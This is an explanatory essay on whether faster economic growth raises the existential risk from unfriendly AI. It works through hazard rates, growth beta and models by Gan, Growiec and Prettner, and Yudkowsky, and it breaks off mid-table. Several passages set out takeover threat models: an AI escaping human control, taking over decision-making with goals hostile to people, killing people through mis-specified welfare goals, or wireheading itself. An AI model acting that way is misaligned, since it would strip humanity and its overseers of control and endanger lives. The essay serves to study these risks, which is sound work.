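# Economic growth, AI progress and the existential risk from unfriendly AI

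## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether faster economic growth makes a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence more or less likely. Growth has been the main source of human welfare in modern times, and small differences in its rate compound. An economy that grows at 4 percent a year doubles in about 18 years, while one that grows at 1 percent takes about 70. Faster growth would ordinarily be the clear choice. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, asked whether worlds with 1 percent growth might have a better chance of a good outcome from AI, since slower growth would leave more time to work out how to make it safe. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should be glad of growth, and was not proposing to slow the world economy.

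The puzzle is hard to dismiss because better technology drives long-run growth and also produces the machines that Yudkowsky feared. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace such worries back at least to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. They also point out that technology can protect people, as vaccines do against plagues, and that a richer society will pay more for safety. Whether growth is good news therefore depends on what one means by "risk" and "growth", and people who disagree often mean different things by both words.

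### The danger and the growth

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, and several million deaths are enough for a catastrophe in this wider sense. A war that killed fifty million people and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang for a person's estimate of the probability of doom, counts both extinction and the permanent incapacitation of humanity, in which people survive but lose their say over the future for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call any such event an existential catastrophe, or "catastrophe" for short.

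An unfriendly AI is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human welfare; a friendly AI is one whose goals do not. An unfriendly AI need not be malicious. A system with a dull goal would qualify if pursuing it left no room for people. A weak system used by a terrorist would not, because the dangerous goals are the terrorist's. Recent authors, including the economist Li Gan, mostly write "misaligned" where Yudkowsky wrote "unfriendly". In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and assumes that the danger rises with capability because a more capable system is better able to escape control.

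Economic growth is the rise in output per person, and better technology drives it in the long run. AI progress is the rise in what AI systems can do. It has no agreed unit and may be faster or slower than economic growth. Gan's model puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an AI that fully automates software engineering and 1 is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A country's output might rise a little or a lot as AI moves from 0 to 1.

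### Adding up risk over time

A risk of 1 percent means little without a time period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Gan works through a simple case. Let the hazard rate be 0.01 a month for a year. The twelve months add up to 0.12, which is the cumulative risk, written H. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly smaller than that, because the hazard in December matters only if the world has come through January to November. To get the exact figure, multiply the chances of surviving each short stretch of the year. As the stretches get shorter, the product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

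1 − e^(−H)

For H = 0.12 this gives about 11 percent.

The correction is tiny over one year. Over ten years at the same hazard rate, H reaches 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula converts it to 70 percent. The conversion also works in reverse. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example, which Gan converts to an H of about 1.386. The example covers a development period of 18 months, so the average hazard rate is nearly 8 percent a month. The 75 percent is a judgment, and converting it to a hazard rate doesn't make it more reliable.

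The formula implies that if the hazard rate stays at some fixed level above zero, however low, H grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that civilisation has some chance of lasting only if H stays finite over the whole future, which roughly requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero. This explains the interest in a "time of perils", the supposed period in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet made itself safe. Anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today and still hopes for a long future must hope that this period ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that writers have mostly asserted the idea without much defence.

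### State risk and step risk

State risk is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, is danger that comes with making an advance, however long that takes. The distinction seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates state risk and step risk with the example of a patient who has severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient runs a small risk of a fatal attack each day, and this state risk accumulates for as long as treatment is delayed. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk of death than any single day of waiting, but the patient runs this step risk only once, during the operation.

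For humanity as a whole, asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* notes that a strike by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because the longer period contains an extra year. Natural risks of this sort are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the combined risk from all natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, so waiting a century would carry a natural risk of less than about one in 8,700. Human-made state risks, such as nuclear war, are presumably much larger, and there is no comparable record from which to estimate them.

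The Forum's entry calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk, but Gan's model treats it as both a state risk and a step risk. Operating an AI system carries state hazard because the system can act against its developers' intentions, and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Training a stronger system carries step hazard because nobody yet knows its properties. The amount of step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan compares this to a climb, with one danger for each day spent high up and another for each stretch of rock. Climbing at half the speed doubles the days of exposure, but the amount of rock to climb stays the same.

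Slowness looks like pure loss in that comparison only because the climbers learn nothing on the way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that delay might leave more time for safety research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on checking that they do. (Capability research is work on making them able to do more.) That extra time could reduce the step risk when the advance comes. But delay also adds years of state risk from other sources and gives other dangerous technologies more time to appear first. The balance depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan treats as the central unknown because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of it removes.

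### Four quantities that the debate confuses

The claim that a burst of technological progress would "raise the risk" could be about the risk this year, the risk at a given level of technology, the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, or only how soon it happens. A single change can make some of these worse and others better.

Suppose a world's technology passes through two stages before it becomes permanently safe. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in the early stage and 1 percent a year in the perilous stage. If each stage lasts 40 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.04 plus 0.4, and the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is about 36 percent. If everything runs twice as fast, H halves to 0.22 and the probability falls to about 20 percent. In year 30, however, the fast world has already entered the perilous stage and the slow world has not, so people alive that year face ten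 times the risk in the fast world. The example assumes that the risk at each level of technology is the same in both worlds. Someone who looks only at the annual figures will wrongly conclude that speed makes survival less likely.

All the danger in that example is state risk. Step risk behaves differently, as in the "Russian roulette" model of the economist Charles Jones, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss. In that model, each new technology is an experiment with some chance of disaster, like a pull of the trigger. If humanity is going to run a fixed series of these experiments, running them sooner changes when a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is. Stopping before the last experiments would lower the probability. The date still matters to the people concerned, since a catastrophe in 2140 instead of 2040 would spare everyone who would have died in the earlier one.

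The models need a separate theory of how risky each level of technology is, and they differ on it. In their simplest model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate take any positive value at each level, so it can rise for a while and then fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario in which the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If nothing offsets this increase, a world that keeps growing has no chance of surviving forever, because its hazard rate never falls. Much of the disagreement about growth comes from the choice between these two assumptions.

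Confusing the risk in one period with the risk of ever suffering a catastrophe also distorts estimates of what a precaution is worth. Thorstad takes up cumulative risk first in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how estimates of the value of reducing existential risk came out too high. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, halving it for the present century greatly benefits people now alive, but raises the chance of surviving ten centuries only from about 11 percent to about 12 percent.

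### Three things that "growth" may mean

"Growth" can mean economy-wide growth in output, investment in AI, or advances in AI research. An argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Broad output growth covers everything an economy produces, including housing and haircuts, and research accounts for a small part of it. Output and research can grow at different rates. For example, a new cold war might well depress trade and incomes while governments poured money into military AI.

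Investment in AI means spending on things such as chips and data centres. It can rise sharply even while investors doubt that it will be profitable. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the AI-related capital spending of Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier; the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in a day after they announced their results.

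Advances in AI research are stronger models and better methods. Spending helps produce them, but much of it goes to other things. In Gan's scenario, an AI company at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. An extra data centre may therefore contribute less to these advances than its cost suggests.

Bostrom's 2014 book considered computer hardware separately from other kinds of progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance because it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it with less understanding. Someone could accept that and still want the whole economy to grow faster.

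### Why the question is live, and who holds what

In late 2026 companies and legislators are making decisions that depend on these distinctions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Yet in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, as *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training,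 urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gave January as the earliest start.

Yudkowsky suggested that slower growth lowers the risk. The AI Futures Project applies a similar idea to AI alone and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue instead that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A third view is that growth affects when the danger comes more than how large it is. Supporters of differential development would rather speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones than speed up or slow down everything. Jones and Bostrom have each asked instead how much risk the gains from AI would justify.

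One can also claim only that the risk from AI is largest in the futures where growth is high. The growth beta measures this association. It is the number of percentage points by which a risk rises, on average across possible futures, for each extra percentage point of growth. It could be large even if growth caused none of the risk.

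## Why AI risk is highest in the futures where growth and AI research succeed

### From market beta to growth beta

In finance, beta measures how strongly an asset's return moves with the return on the whole market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to gain 2 percentage points for each extra point that the market gains, and to lose 2 for each point that the market loses. A share with a beta of 0 has no tendency to move with the market, and one with a negative beta tends to do well when most others do badly. The formula is

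beta = Cov(asset return, market return) / Var(market return)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together and below them together. The variance, Var, is the average squared distance of one quantity from its own average. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a result in points of return per point of market movement.

Analysts estimate betas from past prices. Babina (2025), for example, links companies' investment in AI workers between 2010 and 2018 to a rise in their betas. That result is about the risk of owning a company's shares, and it has no bearing on whether AI might kill the shareholders. To get from one to the other, replace the asset's return with the risk of a catastrophe, and the market's return with economic growth:

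growth beta = Cov(risk, growth) / Var(growth)

The averages now run over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can estimate a growth beta from historical records, because history has followed only one path and contains no AI catastrophe. The number summarizes someone's beliefs about the future and is no more reliable than those beliefs. Markets offer little help, and Bostrom's early paper *Existential risks* remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since even a winning bettor could not collect.

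The analogy with finance also fails because an existential catastrophe during a boom destroys the boom too. A financial loss in good times usually hurts less, because the owner's other assets are doing well.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They give the average growth rate and the chance of each kind of catastrophe over the next fifty years in three scenarios. "Collapse" means a permanent breakdown from causes other than AI, such as war or running out of resources.

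| Future | Probability | Growth per year | AI risk | Collapse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0.3 | 0.5% | 1% | 8% |
| Trend | 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Boom | 0.2 | 8% | 20% | 2% |

Average growth is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 2.75 percent. The same calculation for AI risk gives 6.8 percent. Stagnation is 2.25 points below average on growth and 5.8 points below on risk, while the boom is 5.25 and 13.2 points above. Multiplying the two differences for each future, weighting the products by probability and adding them gives a covariance of 18.45. The variance of growth is 7.31, so the growth beta of AI risk is 18.45 / 7.31, or about +2.5. On average, a future with one more point of growth has 2.5 points more AI risk.

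For the collapse risk, the covariance is −4.8 and the growth beta is about −0.7, so this risk tends to be lower when growth is higher.

The same table can be used to work out how likely the boom is, given the outcome. Learning only that an AI catastrophe was going to happen would raise the chance of the boom from 20 percent to 59 percent, because the boom accounts for 4 of the 6.8 percentage points of average AI risk. Learning instead that a collapse was coming would lower it to about 8 percent.

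Growth betas add up, like the betas of shares in a portfolio. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, the total risk is 9 percent in stagnation, 9 percent on trend and 22 percent in the boom, and its growth beta is about +1.9. Moving from stagnation to trend changes the mix of the two risks but not their total.

### Why one cause produces both the growth and the danger

The example assumes that AI risk is higher where growth is higher, which the argument still has to establish. An unfriendly AI cannot harm anyone until somebody builds it, and building it takes a long run of successful AI research. If the research stalls because the methods stop working or the money runs out, nobody builds the AI.

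The next premise is that the same research raises output. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers that AI may speed growth by adding to people's ability to innovate, and may also lead to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with theirs. If both premises hold, the futures with the most AI danger also have unusually high growth.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner work out how much growth to expect. They write output as Y = F(X, S). X is "hardware", everything that performs physical action, from muscles to machines. S is "software", the information that directs the action, whether from human thinking or computer programs. Output needs both, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

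As long as some of the thinking has to be human, each added machine helps less, because there are only so many people to direct them. Long-run growth then depends on technology that makes each person's thinking more productive, and Growiec and Prettner use historical data to put that growth at 1.75 percent a year. If programs take over all the thinking, its supply depends on computers, which investment can add much faster than families can add people. Doubling the stock of computers and robots then roughly doubles output, so growth can rise toward the rate at which computing power accumulates, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 percent a year. An economy growing at 20 percent a year doubles in less than four years, compared with 40 years at 1.75 percent.

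This is a model, not a forecast, and it assumes that programs can eventually do every task and that there will be enough energy and other equipment for the extra computers. Growiec and Prettner say that the possibilities on both sides are highly speculative. If AI adds less to growth but is just as dangerous, the growth beta is larger. In the worked example, if growth in the boom is 4 percent instead of 8 and AI risk is still 20 percent, the growth beta rises from 2.5 to about 5.4. A high growth beta can therefore mean that AI is very dangerous or that it does little for the economy.

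Growiec and Prettner go further than Jones and tie the danger to the fastest growth. If people keep making the decisions in companies, governments and armies, they slow down the rest of the economy, and growth cannot explode. The economy can therefore grow at the fastest rate only if AI takes over those decisions. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push in this direction. A firm that insists on human judgment loses to one that does not, so its managers may hand over control even if they would rather keep it.

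Their outcomes form a tree with four forks. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over decision-making with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that its goals do not adjust correctly as circumstances change and people learn more about what is good for them. The probability of doom is

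p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both terms contain p₁ and p₂, so AI doom occurs only on the branch with transformative AI and a takeover, which is also the branch with the growth explosion. Growth stays ordinary without transformative AI and is somewhat higher with transformative AI but no takeover. One of the paper's illustrative calibrations sets p₃ and p₄ at 0.1, which makes the chance of doom after a takeover 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. If p₁ and p₂ were each one half, the overall chance of doom would be a little under 5 percent.

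The tree makes the association look tighter than it probably is. Growiec and Prettner assume that there is no risk without a takeover, and they acknowledge that their focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the main danger is the raw power that a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, and that people who argue about whether it would go rogue have missed this. Even a perfectly obedient machine could make it easier to create dangerous technologies. This would not count as unfriendly AI, but it also depends on AI research succeeding, so the positive association between risk and AI progress does not depend on machines rebelling.

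A more serious weakness is that AI risk is linked less closely to economic growth than to AI progress. A laboratory could build a dangerous system before its products had any visible effect on national output. The catastrophe would then come during a period of ordinary growth, before any boom. How closely economic growth and AI progress move together is an empirical question. Without that link, the argument shows only that AI risk is highest where AI research succeeds, which is close to a truism.

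### A future that goes wrong and a future that never comes

Many older fears about civilisation follow the opposite pattern. In some, oil, metals or fertile soil run out and industry shrinks. In others, a war destroys more than the survivors can rebuild, or research slows to a stop and people live for the rest of history much as they do now. In all of these cases, the rich technological future never arrives, and low growth is either the disaster itself or one of its results.

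The growth beta of resource exhaustion depends on the period over which one measures growth, because an economy that uses up its fuel quickly may grow fast before it crashes. Over a long enough period, the beta is negative because the years of decline outweigh the earlier growth.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, separates these cases by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", the point at which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Human extinction means dying out before that point. Permanent stagnation means surviving but never reaching it. Flawed realization means reaching it in a way that wastes most of its value and cannot be corrected. Subsequent ruination means reaching it without such flaws but later losing everything.

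The table applies his definitions to the relevant dangers. The last column gives the kind of future in which each is most likely.

| What happens | Class | Likeliest with |
|---|---|---|
| Key resources run out and industry never recovers | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Low growth |
| A stable world regime blocks new technology for good | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Low growth |
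| Civilisation falls and rebuilds without end | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | Low growth |
| An AI kills everyone and soon breaks down | Human extinction | High growth |
| Machines replace people and build a rich world that no conscious being enjoys | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | High growth |
| Mature technology starts out in good use, but the arrangement was bound to decay | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | High growth |
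| A sound and mature civilisation meets a hostile power from outside | Subsequent ruination | High growth |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include a machine. If an AI killed every human being and went on working, the result might therefore count as flawed realization, with the machine as humanity's unworthy successor. Whether it was a catastrophe at all would depend on what the machine was like. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which the machines lack consciousness, so there is great wealth but arguably nobody to benefit from it. Someone who thinks conscious, happy machines would be worthy successors will count fewer of the boom futures as disasters and so arrive at a lower growth beta. If existential risk is defined only by the fate of human beings, all the futures in which AI kills everyone count as disasters.

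The classification also gives a reason to expect the dangers of high growth to dominate. A collapse is existential only if it is permanent, and Bostrom points out that a ruined civilisation would probably be rebuilt in time. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. Recurrent collapse would need an unusual cause that destroys civilisation every time without ever causing human extinction. A plateau seems unlikely while technology is changing as fast as it is now. Bostrom concludes that most of the existential risk over the next century probably comes from future breakthroughs that greatly extend human power, including machine intelligence. He admits that no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities to such scenarios.

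### Output can outlast the people

Failures of the older kind, such as running out of energy, show up in economic statistics because the economy produces less. An AI takeover might not show up, because a fully automated economy no longer needs people as workers, so their deaths need not reduce production.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which a takeover could fail. Three of them have this feature outright.

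The simplest case is an AI whose goals give no weight to people. Its aim might be to produce as many paperclips as possible, as in Bostrom's well-known example. Each year the stock of machines grows by whatever output is left after paperclip production and wear and tear, and no output goes to human consumption. People lose the energy and materials they live on, and in the model they die at once. The stock of machines and output continue to grow as before.

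In another case, the AI pursues a definition of human welfare that covers most of what people consume but omits something they cannot live without, such as fresh water, oxygen or some nutrient. Providing the omitted good uses resources and adds nothing to the measured goal, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. People may not notice for a long time, because they stay alive and enjoy the boom as long as nobody knows how to produce the other goods without the omitted one. They die once a new invention makes that possible.

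The definition can also be too wide, so that the AI counts something lethal as consumption. Growiec and Prettner's examples include an addictive drug that induces bliss, a deadly virus and a lethal nanobot (a microscopic machine). Here too, people are safe until someone or something invents the lethal good. A technical success triggers the catastrophe, and growth is fast before it and can continue after it.

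In the fourth case, the AI cares about people but does not take into account some side effects of growth, because its goals became fixed before anybody understood the danger. The hazard rate rises with consumption, and nothing offsets it. Some side effects are triggering events, such as a nuclear war. Others build up in the body, as pollutants do, or in the mind, as people lose their purpose and their ties to each other in an automated world. This case can end in extinction, or with people alive but permanently without power. Output would keep growing while people survived, but if they died out, the AI would have no reason to keep producing, since its goal was their welfare.

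In the fifth case, measured output booms and then crashes because the AI stops working while people are still alive. The AI might alter itself so that it registers success without doing anything, which researchers call wireheading. By then people cannot run the factories or understand the technology. They have to rebuild without the AI, possibly during violent conflict, and they might fail.

People could also lose control of the economy gradually. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a world in which AI systems replace workers and autonomous corporations out-compete human institutions, until machines carry out most of the trade and consumption. Most people would then have no purchasing power to pay for what humanity needs to survive. No single organisation would have chosen this outcome, so none would have been responsible for making it safe.

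GDP, the standard measure of a country's output, could mislead in such a world. Suppose output starts at 100 and people consume 60 of it. The economy grows by 25 percent a year for ten years, and output reaches about 931. Meanwhile, machines buy more and more from each other, and the share of output that people consume falls from 60 percent to 1 percent, so they now consume only about 9. GDP per person has risen more than ninefold, but the average person's consumption has fallen by more than four fifths. These numbers are also invented, but the definition of GDP allows them. Growiec and Prettner list GDP per person among the imperfect stand-ins for human flourishing that people have learned to pursue, and they warn that such measures tend to fail when someone optimises hard for them.

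High growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is safe. It counts against some other dangers, since a booming economy is probably not about to run out of energy. But a friendly AI would produce a boom, and so would an AI that needed only one more invention to kill everybody. An observer would have to look for warnings in other things, such as who makes the important decisions or how much of the economy's output still reaches people.

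### Whether a future without advanced AI is a loss in itself

Low-growth futures seem comparatively safe from AI, but some people consider low growth a catastrophe of another kind. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an essay about the investor Peter Thiel's thought, Thiel believes that stagnation inevitably leads to conflict, because people who cannot expect more for everyone will fight over what there is. On this view, AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, so people should accept more risk from new technologies in return for growth.

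Each step in this argument is open to challenge. Slow growth may sharpen conflicts over who gets what, but many societies with almost no growth have gone for long periods without destroying themselves, so "inevitably" seems too strong. Showing that AI is the only available source of growth would require a survey of the alternatives, from energy to medicine. The danger of war is a reason to accept some extra risk from AI, but not an unlimited amount. In the worked example, the 8 percent risk of collapse in stagnation already allows for such wars, and AI risk in the boom is still more than twice as large. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more carefully that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists, which is part of the case for faster growth.

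Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have a better argument for eventually building advanced AI. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies of it. He estimates that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to at least 10^16 human lives. If civilisation spread through space and ran minds on computers, his lower bound is about 10^52 lives. Almost none of those lives would exist if humanity never got beyond its present technology. Expansion on that scale may well require advanced AI, in which case refusing ever to build it would forfeit most of humanity's potential future, even if the result was peaceful.

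If the stagnation in the worked example has a 10 percent chance of lasting forever, and permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe alongside the other two, the growth beta of total existential risk falls from about +1.9 to about +0.9. At a 20 percent chance it is close to zero, and above that it is negative. The growth beta of AI risk stays at 2.5 throughout. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about whether a high-growth future is riskier, because they disagree about how likely stagnation is to be permanent.

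A one-in-five chance of permanent stagnation seems high, since even five hundred slow years would not be permanent. Bostrom himself argues that a plateau is less likely to hold over longer periods, because something will eventually break the pattern. He also writes that a delay of even several million years is brief compared with what is at stake. The argument from lost potential supports developing advanced AI at some point, if it can be made safe, but gives very little support to doing so soon. Bostrom says explicitly that the shortest path may not be the best one.

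One reason to still take the objection seriously is that a world that gave up AI for good would probably need some lasting power to enforce the ban. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks technological change, and Thiel fears something similar, a single world government, as the essay on him also describes. The danger would then come more from the enforcement than from the slow growth, and a decade of weak productivity would not create it.

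### A boom as a sign of the best and the worst

A friendly AI would make the economy grow just as fast as an unfriendly one, and perhaps for longer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", is on the same branch of the tree as doom because both follow an AI takeover. They differ in the AI's goals, which can't be inferred from growth. Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* compares the arrival of such AI to a filter, a threshold beyond which civilisation either speeds up sharply or disappears.

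The good outcome therefore has a positive growth beta too. If the worked example also includes a chance of lasting, AI-made abundance of 0 percent in stagnation, 2 percent on trend and 60 percent in the boom, the growth beta of abundance is about +8.5, more than three times that of AI risk. Anyone who held these beliefs and then saw growth take off should become both more afraid and more hopeful. Whether they should be glad overall depends on how they weigh a 60 percent chance of abundance against a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, which growth beta doesn't measure.

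Financial market prices are ambiguous in the same way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that standard theory predicts higher real interest rates whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction, since both give them less reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) likewise finds that "bliss" and "doom" have the same implications for asset prices, because an extra dollar is worth nothing if everyone already has everything or if nobody is left to spend it.

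Growth is still a useful signal because it separates futures in which AI matters a great deal from those in which it does not. A person who thinks a takeover has a 19 percent chance of ending badly should worry much more once a takeover looks likely, even though the good outcome has become more likely too. AI risk therefore still has a positive growth beta, although the chance of a good outcome also rises with growth.

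### Association and cause

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is friendly AI), Yudkowsky originally asked whether slower growth is "good news", meaning whether it indicates a lower risk from unfriendly AI. We can answer that without knowing how changing the growth rate would affect the risk.

The two questions come apart easily. Imagine a country where growth is 2 percent a year and AI risk is 2 percent, unless one of two things happens. A breakthrough in AI would add 4 points to growth and 10 points to risk. Better crops would add 1 point to growth and would have no effect on AI. Each has an even chance, and neither makes the other more likely. This gives four equally likely futures:

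| Future | Growth | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Better crops only | 3% | 2% |
| AI breakthrough only | 6% | 12% |
| Both | 7% | 12% |

The growth beta is about +2.4, and the breakthrough accounts for all of it by raising both growth and AI risk. Comparing the first two rows, or the last two, shows that extra growth from farming doesn't change the risk. A minister who took the beta for a causal effect would expect better crops to raise AI risk by 2.4 points, and might cancel agricultural research to keep people safe. That would make the country poorer without reducing the risk.

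The growth beta also depends on how variable the rest of the economy is. If better crops added 4 points to growth instead of 1, the growth beta would fall to 1.25 even though AI would be just as dangerous, because growth would be a worse indicator of whether the breakthrough had happened. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI may therefore report growth betas that differ by a factor of two.

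The sign of growth beta can mislead policymakers, because it can be positive even when faster growth would reduce risk. Suppose the richer farming country spends part of its extra income on safety research, which lowers the risk by 1 point. The growth beta falls only from 2.4 to 2.3, and high-growth futures are still much more dangerous on average, but growth from better crops now makes the country safer. If the extra income went into data centres for capability research instead, the same crops would make the country less safe, and the growth beta would again be clearly positive. Whether faster growth raises or lowers the danger depends on where the additional income goes and what it speeds up.

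## The case that slower growth lowers the risk

Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth explains much of what makes modern life better than medieval life. In 2013 he still thought growth would be good in any future where technology kept advancing at a steady pace. He doubted this only if advanced AI was going to determine how everything turned out, because a faster economy might then make the AI less likely to be friendly.

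### A race between two kinds of research

Yudkowsky began by claiming that somebody will sooner or later build an AI that can improve itself far beyond human ability, and that the future depends on whether researchers learn how to give it good goals first. If they do, the result could be extremely good, but a method that was ready five years after the AI was built would be too late to help.

He thought Friendly AI would require a long series of insights. Researchers would need a theory of stable self-improvement, so that an AI keeps its goals while it rewrites itself. They would also need to solve goal transfer, which means getting the right goals into the machine. He expected this work to resemble mathematics, where researchers need one result before they can look for the next. He thought the most likely reason for failure was the number of successive insights needed to reach a theory of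 stable self-improvement.

Work on unfriendly AI is easier to divide among teams than work on friendly AI, because the builders don't need to understand why the system works. Many teams can each contribute a piece, and somebody can combine the pieces until the whole is powerful enough. Unfriendly AI probably also benefits more from computing power, since more of it can make up for a poor design.

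Growth then leaves less time to prevent unfriendly AI. A richer world has more AI researchers and computers, which help most with work that is easy to divide. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world in which the default path led to unfriendly AI in 2055 rather than 2035. He half-jokingly considered looking for investments that would pay off if the rich countries stagnated indefinitely, because most of the worlds that survive might be stagnant ones. In the joke, as in a growth beta, growth is a sign of danger, but the underlying argument is that growth increases the danger.

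He anticipated the replies that growth gives charities more money for safety, produces more geniuses who might work on it, and could bring forward technology that makes people cleverer. But growth also gives the rest of the AI field more money and more geniuses. He warned that anyone who counts one good effect and ignores the earlier deadline can always find an argument for growth.

He did not recommend slowing growth, since any attempt would probably achieve very little and many ways of trying would be risky. But he was also reluctant to publish his own ideas for raising growth, such as a network of robotic electric cars, in case they worked and left everyone worse off.

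One reader suspected status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for things as they are, and asked whether a well-meaning person should try to lower growth if it were 2 percentage points higher. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the answer is yes, wherever that could be done safely and with few downsides. He was cautious because interfering has downsides, and he never claimed that the present growth rate was the right one.

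### Why it matters how the work divides

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats time as an economic resource that he calls "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. Intel, the chip maker, could have afforded many more researchers, but it did not double their number to bring out new chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers from this that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on discoveries it had not yet made.

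Suppose, for example, that unfriendly AI takes 400 researcher-years of work, which can be divided freely, and that a team of 20 finishes it in 20 years. Friendly AI takes 18 insights, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. A tenth of each year's work, such as checking calculations, can be shared among the staff. The safety team finishes in 18 years, two years before the unfriendly AI team.

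Now double the staff on both sides. The builders finish in 10 years. The safety team halves only the tenth that it can share, so each insight takes 0.95 years and the whole chain takes 17.1. It is now seven years late. In general, if a share p of a job can be divided among the staff, multiplying the staff by n leaves this fraction of the original time:

(1 − p) + p/n

The builders can divide all of their work among more people (p = 1), so doubling their staff halves the time they need. The safety team can divide only a tenth of its work (p = 0.1), so it still needs at least 90 percent of the original time however many people it adds. Giving both teams the same increase in staff therefore reversed the order in which they finished.

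Yudkowsky argues that research scales badly with the number of researchers. He has the impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite vastly more scientists in the later period, though he admits that he is judging many fields he barely knows. He also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of over 50,000 participants, but adds that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussions during the game.

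Even if this evidence is sound, it applies to all research, and the argument requires safety research to be *more* serial than AI capabilities research. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking so was that safety research looked more mathematical and more dependent on insight, though he claimed only that the opposite view had even less support. A commenter argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people work together on problems that seem naturally serial, and have opened up new areas of mathematics quite quickly. If so, the safety team's p is larger than 0.1 and the team falls less far behind.

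### Christiano's five conditions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument required five conditions to be true at once, and he could not see how anyone could give any of them a probability above one half. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

| Condition | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
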